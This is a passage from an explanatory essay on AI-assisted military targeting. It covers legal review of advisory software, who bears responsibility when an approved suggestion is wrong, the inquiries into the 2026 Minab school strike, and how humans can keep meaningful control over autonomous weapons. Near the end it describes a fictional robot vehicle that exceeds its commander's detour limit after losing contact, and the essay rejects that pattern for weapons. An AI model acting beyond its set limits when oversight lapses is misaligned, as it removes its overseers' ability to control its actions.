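If 10% of the names are wrong, the check catches half of the errors, and each one caught saves one life, the left side is 0.05 lives saved per name checked. With a ten-minute delay, the check would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if each fighter killed more than eight people a day. With a week's delay, it would do so if each fighter killed more than one person every 126 days, which is plausible in heavy fighting.

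So if there are enough reviewers to keep names from piling up, the reply is a weak argument against a ten-minute check. It is much stronger against a week's wait, or when a particular fighter is about to fire a rocket. The law does not weigh lives this mechanically, and it counts military advantages other than lives saved, such as surprise. An army may have good reason to strike many targets in one night before the enemy can scatter, but it can usually check the names beforehand.

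### Does advisory software need a legal review?

Armed forces could find many of a program's faults before any analyst has to rely on it. Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties that develop or acquire a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify whether software that only gives advice falls into one of these categories.

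The argument against reviewing decision-support systems as weapons is that they apply no force. Maps, radios and spreadsheets also help officers choose targets, and nobody reviews them as weapons. A manual on air and missile warfare, drafted by a group of experts and published by Harvard University, defines "means of warfare" as weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attack. Under that definition, a program that produces a list of names is not a means of warfare unless it is part of a weapon system, for instance because it is connected to a launcher.

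Klonowska argued in 2020 that this is too narrow and that states should consider reviewing systems that influence offensive decisions, even if they are not weapons. She proposed a four-part test for deciding which ones to review. The word "method" supports her case because it covers how forces fight as well as their equipment. A standing procedure in which software names people, analysts take 20 seconds to approve them and aircraft bomb their homes is arguably a method of warfare. The same software might need no review if analysts used it only to sort documents.

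States that are not parties to Additional Protocol I have no duty under Article 36, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. But the duty to verify gives every armed force a reason to test this software, however lawyers classify it. An analyst cannot measure a program's error rate while using it, so they can assess its reliability only if someone has already tested it under similar conditions. Human Rights Watch goes further and says that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand.

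A useful review would cover the whole procedure, including how often the program is wrong, how many of its errors the approvers catch in the time they have, and whether either figure changes after a software update or a move to another region. If Article 36 applies, a party to the Protocol must carry out its legal review before using the system. But it doesn't have to publish the results, so people outside the armed force may never learn them.

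## Who is responsible when an approved suggestion was wrong?

When someone approves a wrong suggestion, the state may have broken its obligations, a person may have committed a crime, and someone may deserve blame. These are separate matters, so a state may be responsible for an attack in which nobody committed a crime, and an officer may deserve blame for carelessness even if no court could convict them.

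### The state answers either way

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. That covers an officer who approves a suggested target and an officer who switches on a gun that then fires by itself. If either attack violates the law of war, the state is still responsible, even if a machine picked the target or a subordinate pressed the button too quickly.

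Hitting the wrong target is not always a violation, because the state only has to do what is feasible, which includes giving its analysts enough time. Amoroso and colleagues discuss the reported use of Lavender in Gaza. They argue that if the military knew that about 10% of the names were wrong, it accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it was not allowed to attack, and Israel is responsible for that. This argument holds only if the military could feasibly have caught many of these errors, because some mistakes are virtually certain in any long bombing campaign.

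A harder case arises when a state responds with force to a false warning that it is under attack. Lawyers disagree about whether such an honest mistake excuses the state, and the question could become urgent if software misreads a missile launch.

A state can be responsible without admitting it. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on flight 655, but did not accept legal liability. A state is responsible for what its forces do whether or not a person approved the attack, so the approval mainly affects whether individuals are responsible.

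### Is pressing the button the same as deciding?

A common argument for holding the operator responsible runs as follows:

1. The operator pressed the button.
2. Whoever presses the button makes the decision.
3. Whoever makes the decision is responsible for the result.

When a vehicle's protection system shoots at a grenade, nobody has time to approve the shot, so responsibility lies with the people who designed, bought and switched on the system.

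When a weapon waits for approval, the operator's button press is one cause of the attack, but it may not be a decision. One test is whether the operator would have answered differently if the target had been different. The officer in the earlier example who had one second and saw only a label would have approved the attack whether the target was a rocket launcher or a lorry, so that officer only passed on a decision that the software, or the people who configured it, had already made.

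An operator who can't judge a suggestion can still refuse it. This is a good reason to hold an analyst responsible for blindly approving a name on a list, since leaving a name unapproved usually puts nobody in immediate danger. The analyst has chosen to risk someone else's life, and pressure from a commander reduces the blame for that choice but doesn't remove it. The option to refuse is a much weaker reason to blame a sailor with a missile seconds from the ship, because refusing blindly also risks the crew's lives.

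It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they knew or should have found out, and for what they had the power to change, than to automatically blame whoever made the decision. An officer can examine the evidence carefully and still make a wrong decision without being at fault. A commander who never touched the console may be more to blame than the person who did.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

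The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not states. Under its *Rome Statute*, it is a war crime to intentionally attack civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

Article 30 of the statute, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt only if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. If an officer attacked a lorry because they honestly believed it was a rocket launcher, they meant to attack the vehicle but not civilians, and so have a defence.

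Article 32 doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who never opened the file may therefore have a better defence than one who opened it, had doubts and approved the strike anyway. Judges can limit this by inferring knowledge when someone avoided the evidence because they suspected what it would show. But that inference doesn't cover an officer who suspected nothing and skipped the file out of laziness or haste.

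Lawyers disagree about whether people who see a risk and accept it are criminally responsible. Criminal law calls this recklessness or, in a somewhat stricter form, *dolus eventualis*. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that Article 30 excludes both, citing the ICC's Katanga case. Trial judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. They held that attacking civilians "wilfully", the word used in Additional Protocol I, includes doing so recklessly.

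Even the broader view would often not cover the person who approved a suggestion. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, argues that including *dolus eventualis* would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. But she finds that in most cases, people who work with such machines would not meet even this lower standard, because the machine changes what they perceive and understand. Automation bias is a plausible example. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may not think about the risk at all, and so would not have knowingly accepted it.

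Whether a system requires the operator's approval or only allows a veto also affects what a prosecutor can charge. An operator who approves an attack has done something that leads to it, while one who doesn't veto an attack or stop a supervised weapon is accused of failing to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but instead targets a bus full of civilians.

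According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a person can seemingly commit a crime by failing to act only if the crime is defined by its result. The Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct, such as directing an attack at civilians, while the parallel crimes in the Protocol require death or serious injury. A supervisor who watched the weapon approach the bus and did nothing might therefore be guilty under a national law based on the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. The supervisor could be guilty only if there had been time to stop the weapon.

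### One wrong name, three people

Suppose a program marks a plumber as a militant because he shares a name with one. An analyst approves the suggestion after 20 seconds, and an air strike kills the plumber and his family. The analyst's commander had demanded 100 names a day and knew from a sample that about 10% were wrong. An engineer at the company that wrote the program knew that it confused people with the same name.

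The analyst would probably be acquitted at the ICC because they believed the suggestion. That would change if a colleague had told the analyst who the man was. An order to approve the name anyway would be an excuse only if the analyst was legally bound to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. National military law can go further. American service members, for instance, can be punished for neglecting their duties even if they intended no harm.

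Under Article 28, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than knowledge. But as the legal website Rethinking SLIC points out, command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and an analyst who made an honest mistake did not commit one. A commander who leaves analysts too little time to notice errors may therefore be harder to convict than that standard suggests.

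A prosecutor could also charge the commander under Article 25, because a person can commit a crime through someone else who is not guilty. The prosecutor would have to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge. If each name has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so the commander was practically certain that some of the day's targets would be civilians.

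The defence would answer that the commander meant every attack to hit a militant and did not know which ones would not. With an error rate of 10%, that answer would probably succeed at the ICC. It would be much less convincing if 60 of the 100 names were wrong, or if the commander had rejected a quick check that would have caught most of the errors.

The engineer is the hardest to hold criminally responsible. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and selling a program with a known fault is not enough. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, says it is also unclear when programmers, or the officials who review a new weapon's legality, would count as having caused a war crime. She expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen.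 This engineer foresaw the mistake that killed the plumber, so purpose would be harder to prove than causation.

Civil courts offer little help, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed on flight 655 sued the American government and companies that helped build the Vincennes' Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because American law bars claims arising from combat.

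### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. Bo cites Elish's work on aviation, where responsibility stayed focused on pilots even as control shifted to automated systems.

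In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, although the company had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking for when Uber's software was driving. But police found that the driver had been streaming a television show, so she was partly at fault. People in a moral crumple zone may have done something wrong and still receive more than their share of the blame.

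The "responsibility gap" is the opposite problem, in which nobody can be blamed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a programmer can't fairly be blamed for behaviour nobody could predict, a commander can't be blamed for a machine that chooses its own targets, and the machine itself can't be punished. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) includes cases in which a human relied on an algorithm, so human approval does not necessarily close the gap.

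The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that wars have always had such gaps. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it is a tank, is not a war criminal either, so he argues that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they make the gap larger. His first point is supported by a 2015 case in which an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that they had not known it was a hospital.

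Bo accepts that the gap is old but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors when the two arise together. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The person who estimated civilian casualties felt pushed by the commander, and the commander relied on information that seemed sound. Software also contributes to such decisions but can't be blamed for them.

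Military practice doesn't fully fit either theory. An army board wanted to reprimand the officer directing the Patriot batteries in 2003, which looks like a moral crumple zone. But the Vincennes' air-defence adviser received a letter of censure that his superiors later withdrew, and nobody else was punished. Operators can't know in advance whether they will be punished for a mistake. Amoroso and colleagues cite an argument that this uncertainty encourages operators to follow the machine, because they can blame the software if it is wrong but will be blamed personally if they override it and are wrong.

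The best answer to Sparrow is that people chose the system, tested it, authorised it and decided how fast others had to work with it. They can be to blame for an error they could not predict, because they could predict that the system would make some. Armed forces can dismiss or discipline them and states can pay compensation, but the ICC will rarely be able to convict them. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a system of "war torts" under which states would pay for civilian harm whether or not the attack was lawful. Victims would no longer have to prove what anyone was thinking, but no individual would have to answer for the mistake.

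### The inquiries into the Minab school strike

The American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it is to divide responsibility among many people. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation described it anonymously in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions, not a single catastrophic one:

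- The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes with Maven.
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
- Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, says that this is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
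- The Pentagon had cut US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

The officials said the site went into Maven with its old military classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that this does not establish that the software decided on the attack by itself. But each reviewer may have approved the target believing that Maven had already checked the age of the intelligence. If so, whoever let them believe this may deserve more blame than the person who gave the final approval.

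A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that its failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies the mission's claims.

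The finding is more useful against the state than against any individual. A prosecutor would still have to show what a particular person knew, and "beyond negligence" may mean only recklessness, which is probably not enough for a conviction under Article 30 of the Rome Statute. The statute also has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could not normally hear the case.

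The Straits Times reported in October, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, that officials intended to delay the investigation's report until after the elections. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months.

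Bo wrote in 2025 that no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting system. Press accounts of Minab mention no charges. No public military guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle who is responsible for a wrong suggestion.

### What records an inquiry would need

Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles to tracing responsibility. One is the "black box", software whose outputs nobody can fully explain. The other is the problem of "many hands", which arises when many people shape a system between its design and its use. Good records would help with both.

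| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The suggestion, the software version and the data used | Whether the program made the error or repeated one in its data |
| The screen as the officer saw it | What the officer knew, and what was one click away |
| When the suggestion appeared, when it expired and when the officer answered | How long the decision window was, and how much of it the officer used |
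| Which files the officer opened, and how many other suggestions were waiting | Whether the officer could check the evidence, and tried to |
| Orders about pace, and the settings for what counts as a target | Who created the time pressure and accepted the error rate |
| Test results and fault reports, with the names of those who received them | What commanders and developers knew beforehand |

Investigators can find out why a program made a suggestion without fully understanding how the program works. If they have the version and data that produced the suggestion, they can correct one entry and run the program again. At Minab, they could replace the old military classification with the analyst's observations from 2019. If the site then disappeared from the recommended targets, the outdated entry would be the likely cause. If it stayed on the list, they would have to check for a fault in the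 software or examine what the staff had added.

Records of the officer's actions are harder to interpret. A log can show that a file was open for ten minutes, but not that anyone read it. The log is more informative if it shows that the file was never opened, or that the officer approved the suggestion two seconds after it appeared. Even then, investigators would need to know whether the officer had already been watching the target.

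If a vehicle's protection system kills a bystander while intercepting a grenade, there is no human approval of the interception to examine. Investigators would need the sensor data to see what the system reacted to, and a record of who switched it on and what that person knew about people nearby.

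## Can humans keep control when nobody can intervene in time?

Whoever switches on a vehicle's protection system makes the last human decision before it shoots at a grenade. Some writers think this person controls the weapon, because they chose where and when it may fire. Others think nobody controls a weapon that picks its own targets. The dispute is largely about meaningful human control, the standard that human involvement in the use of force must be more than a formality.

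### What "meaningful" was meant to exclude

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises the group's three requirements. The people behind an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result.

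Horowitz and Scharre illustrate control that isn't "meaningful" with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers. But Horowitz and Scharre consider the pilot in control, because the pilot weighs the sensor data against knowledge of the weapon and the situation.

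In Horowitz and Scharre's version of human control, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful. The armed force must also have tested the weapon and trained the operators to control it effectively. None of this requires a person to approve each shot. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that fire under human supervision. Horowitz and Scharre argue that people control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and switching it off when the situation changes.

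Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2014. It would have required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. They reply that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. That is true, but a rock lands within seconds, roughly where the thrower was looking. When a weapon searches for targets for hours, the situation has much more time to change.

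### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their account on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea to machines and arrived at two conditions:

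- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

*Tracking* is a matter of degree. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, it depends more on how closely a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals than on any direct causal link between them. On this account, someone ready to press the button can have less control than someone who set the rules an hour earlier and is no longer present.

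Suppose a captain leaves a close-in gun in automatic mode, wanting it to destroy only missiles that would hit the ship. If a missile veers away, the gun's computer calculates that it will no longer hit the ship, and the gun doesn't fire. In that respect the gun tracks the captain's reasons. But if a friendly jet flies towards the ship at a missile's speed, the gun may shoot at it even though the captain has an overwhelming reason not to.

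How much this matters depends on what is around the ship. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes that a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. On an empty ocean, the relevantly similar situations include missiles but no aircraft, so switching the gun to automatic destroys only missiles. Near a carrier whose jets are returning, they include a jet on the wrong heading, and the same order could kill its crew. The commander therefore has control on the empty ocean but not near the carrier, even though the gun and its settings are the same.

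The gun meets the tracing condition if the captain knows which tests its computer applies, knows that a friendly jet could pass them, and accepts responsibility for switching it on. The officer whose order set off a Patriot launcher in 2003 lacked that understanding. Someone else in the chain may have had it, and the condition requires only one such person, which seems too lenient. An engineer may know how often a computer misclassifies jets, and a captain may know that jets are nearby, but unless someone knows both, nobody understands the risk of leaving the gun on.

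Making an operator approve each burst within one second would not help meet either condition if the console showed only a label. The gun would still respond to the same facts, and nobody would understand it any better.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that tracking is too strict a requirement. His thermostat keeps his office at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, although it cannot detect that a visiting colleague needs the room warmer because of a medical condition. If the colleague falls ill, Wood has been careless, but he has not lost control of the thermostat. Similarly, he argues, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it criminally.

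Wood is right about the ordinary meaning of "control". But if the person firing blindly has *meaningful* control, the standard excludes very little, and we must rely almost entirely on the law of war to prevent bad attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a standard that would also guide engineers. Tracking is more useful for that purpose because, under it, the gun's inability to recognise a friendly jet counts as a fault that someone should fix or work around.

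### High control by default, with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini say the person should catch failures that the weapon's own safeguards miss, make it possible to hold someone criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about human lives. They argue that no single level of control achieves all of this for every weapon. The Dutch government held that commanders can exercise control at the planning stage, which may work when the target is a known bridge but not when the target turns up later. But requiring a person to choose every target would rule out defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which few people object to.

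Their solution makes human choice of the target the default and lets states agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets the level of human involvement. Under their exception for such defences, for example, a person may supervise instead of choosing targets, but only in a well-structured setting. A weapon that attacks people on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians would need human approval for each target, so that someone can check whether an enemy has surrendered. Loitering, learning or operating in a swarm counts in favour of more control, because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

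The default rule matters most for weapons that states have not yet discussed. The ICRC would allow them, within strict limits, unless they target people or are unpredictable. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, a person would have to choose each target for a new weapon until states agreed otherwise. This would make it harder for a government to field a new weapon and claim that no rule covers it. But if exceptions needed consensus, one state could block a defence that everyone else considered harmless.

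Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces themselves sometimes want more human control. An early version could only search for targets by itself after launch, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that a person could guide to a chosen target with a laser.

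The exception for supervised defences does not quite fit vehicle protection systems, because the crew has no time to override the response to a grenade. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also allow full autonomy where the limits on space and time are tight enough that the targeting decision can still be traced reliably to a person. A system that reacts only to projectiles a few tens of metres from the vehicle could qualify, provided the crew knows whether anyone is within reach of the fragments.

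In 2026, Amoroso, Mauri and colleagues extended the model to decision-support systems. They require that people be able to check whether the software's picture of the situation is accurate, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, estimate the effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice. They consider catching failures the most important human function. A person is always present when software only gives advice, so their presence doesn't show that they could have caught an error.

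To make this possible, they want displays that slow down important decisions and flag likely over-reliance, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that makes users sceptical. They give no trial results for these measures, so their model is better supported as an account of what control requires than as a way to achieve it.

### Control before the weapon is switched on

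Wood borrows the philosopher Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. Some of the limits they can set are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also program a weapon to shut down after an hour, keep an anti-tank weapon out of farmland, or send it out at night, when few farmers are driving heavy machinery.

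Another option is to make the weapon fire only if several sensors agree. Suppose each of two sensors mistakes a bulldozer for a tank 5% of the time and recognises a real tank 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the rate of false matches to 0.25% but cuts recognition of real tanks to 81%. However, a bulldozer is heavy and loud, so a seismic sensor and a microphone will often make the same mistake, and the rate of false matches could be close to 5%. A camera that detects turrets might help more than another sensor that reacts to the engine.

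In a 2019 paper on target profiles, Article 36 argues that commanders need to know what besides the intended target fits a weapon's profile. For example, an anti-personnel mine might explode under more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine only under more than 150. The heavier setting excludes nearly everyone on foot, but a civilian lorry still fits the profile. The group suggests banning weapons that can change their own profiles, weapons whose profiles people cannot effectively understand, and weapons that target people. Users of other weapons would have to understand them and control where and for how long they operate.

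These limits can be trusted only as far as they have been tested. An enemy who learns a target profile may imitate or avoid it. Horowitz and Scharre note that Pentagon policy calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt.

### A ship's commander sets the limits

Suppose a frigate is sailing past a hostile coast with a gun that can reach two kilometres. The crew cannot examine a missile in its last few seconds of flight, but the commander can decide beforehand what the gun may shoot at:

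| Limit | Setting | What it helps to prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Approaching objects flying at 220 to 1,000 metres a second | Fire at helicopters and boats | The gun ignores slow drones |
| Area | Only the sector facing the coast | Fire towards friendly ships on the other side | A missile from another direction meets no automatic fire |
| Duration | 20 minutes, then back to manual | A gun left on after the danger has passed | Someone may have to renew the setting during an attack |
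| Number | Four engagements, then a new authorisation | A fault that causes one wrong shot after another | A fifth missile may get through |
| Authority | Only the commander may select automatic, but any watch officer may select manual | A change of mode that the commander doesn't know about | A mistaken switch to manual exposes the ship |

The watch officer then has to look out for aircraft that might come within range. If the gun's range is *r*, the aircraft's speed is *v*, and the officer needs time *T* to notice it, judge it and select manual, the officer has to start when the aircraft is at least this far away:

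*B* = *r* + *vT*

*B* is 12 kilometres if the aircraft flies at 250 metres a second and the officer needs 40 seconds. The commander now has 40 seconds to decide the gun's mode, instead of only a few seconds to decide about each missile.

The officer still has to recognise the aircraft. Many anti-ship missiles fly at about the same speed as the aircraft, so a gun that switched to manual for every unknown object would be off when the ship needed it. The officer needs evidence such as altitude, radio contact or a flight plan. If that evidence is missing, the decision is as hard as the one the captain of the Vincennes faced, and the officer still has a time limit, though it falls at a different point.

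Limiting how long the gun stays in automatic mode reduces how often this happens. Suppose an unannounced aircraft comes within the gun's range once every 200 hours on average. If these arrivals are random, the chance of at least one while the gun is in automatic mode for *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/200). That is about 0.17% for 20 minutes and 5.8% for a 12-hour watch.

### The civilian who arrives later

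A commander who sets limits in advance can account only for people who are already in the area or expected to be there. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate this problem with a newer version of Israel's Harpy, which can search for radars for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a hospital. A limit on target types would not help, because the radar would still be a permitted type.

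Wood replies that all weapons carry this risk. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building enemies are firing from knows a civilian could be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not everything the explosion does. A civilian can also step into the path of a bullet already fired.

His examples show that the possibility of an unexpected civilian does not by itself remove control, but the risk differs greatly. A nine-hour search lasts 540 times as long as a shell's one-minute flight. Horowitz and Scharre also point out that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, whereas a grenade explodes only once.

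A commander can use the frigate's calculation to decide whether the risk is acceptable, but only if someone knows roughly how often civilians enter the area. Shipping and flight records can provide that estimate at sea. In a city whose residents are fleeing, past traffic is a poor guide, so the commander is mostly guessing. Advance limits can therefore provide real control over a gun that shoots at missiles above open water, but much less over a weapon that searches for targets among houses.

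### Control at the moment of approval

If a reviewer has minutes to decide, an armed force can also try to improve the approval itself. Most of the supporting evidence comes from civilian experiments.

One proposal is to show reviewers the evidence and ask for their own judgement before revealing what the software recommends. Wood argues that a recommendation seen first affects everything the reviewer thinks afterwards. Amoroso and colleagues make a similar point about anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked online volunteers to replace ingredients in meals with the help of an AI. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to request it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation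 straight away. They did not eliminate it, and volunteers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

If every file on a target list is there because software flagged it, the analyst reviewing the list knows the recommendation before opening a file. Hiding the recommendation would require mixing in files the software had not flagged, and if those made up half of the total, the analyst's work would double.

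A second reviewer could also check each suggestion. If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, together they catch three-quarters. But if each also refuses 5% of the correct suggestions, together they refuse almost 10%. Review also takes up to twice as much staff time. In a simulated flight task in 2000, Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice and to miss what the computer failed to report. This is a good reason not to put two people in front of the same screen, but it is weaker evidence against a second reviewer who works separately and uses a different source.

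Commanders could cap approvals at, for example, six an hour, which would give a fully occupied reviewer an average of ten minutes for each. No published trial of such a cap in a targeting office seems to exist, and it would guarantee reviewers time without ensuring that they paid attention. Its main advantage is that refusals would not count towards the limit, so reviewers would have no reason to approve doubtful names to meet a quota. However, some lawful targets would escape before they were approved. Commanders could also evade the cap by putting a dozen names into one approval, and a cap would be dangerous for an air-defence crew under attack.

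Planting errors among the real suggestions would test reviewers and keep them alert. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If target reviewers behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of errors as the software improves and errors become rarer. Planted errors could partly offset this. Reviewing five planted files a day at ten minutes each would take 50 minutes. The more serious risk is that a planted name could reach an aircrew, so the system would need a reliable way to block it after approval.

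Some direct evidence supports training. In Skitka's 2000 experiment, participants who had learned about automation bias followed wrong advice less often, but they still missed problems that the computer did not report. Training people to be suspicious takes time and may make them doubt a correct missile warning. Amoroso and colleagues also warn that people may accept advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe, and general suspicion would not necessarily correct that. Teaching crews how their particular system fails is probably more useful, but the US Army had not done this for its Patriot crews before 2003.

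### Command, certification and delay

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the goal should be human command instead of human control. They start from mission command, a practice in many Western armed forces in which commanders set the purpose and limits of an operation and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. They say machines should work the same way, because an enemy can jam the data link that continuous control depends on, and because waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed.

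In one fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%, but the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway to save the soldier, and the commander approves later.

That is sensible for an ambulance. But a weapon that worked this way could exceed its limits whenever it lost contact, and an enemy could break contact by jamming it. A weapon that loses its link should keep to its limits or stop. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. Still, "command" fairly accurately describes what the frigate's captain does by setting the limits and leaving each shot to the gun.

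Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 for meaningful human *certification*. Because people under pressure also misidentify targets, she would rely less on their control in the moment and more on rigorous testing to show that a weapon identifies targets better than they do. This approach has the advantage of relying on measurement rather than on an assumption about human judgement.

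Measuring the error rate takes a lot of testing, though. If a weapon makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without an error, in conditions like those of the war, and a major software update could mean repeating them all. A captain also can't learn from certification whether an airliner is nearby tonight, so the captain still has to set limits on the weapon, although certification gives better information for setting them.

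Critics also say that requiring approval when there is less than a second to decide adds delay without adding judgement. A simple choice takes 0.35 seconds, during which a missile flying at 900 metres a second would come 315 metres closer, about a sixth of the gun's range. The operator approving the shot would have seen only a label. The critics are right about this case, unless the operator had been following the track beforehand. Their argument does not apply to a list of suspected militants, where taking ten minutes to check usually does little harm.

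### The Group's wording

Hepworth and colleagues note that the Group of Governmental Experts has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks some states probably found the older phrase too political. He quotes a 2025 draft that requires a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The draft also requires a responsible chain of command.

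Supporters of almost every position can find something in this wording. Certification is supposed to establish predictability and reliability, traceability resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, and the chain of command fits Hepworth and colleagues' proposal. "Context-appropriate" reflects Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that different weapons need different levels of control. But it omits their default, so a government could decide that its weapon needs very little control.

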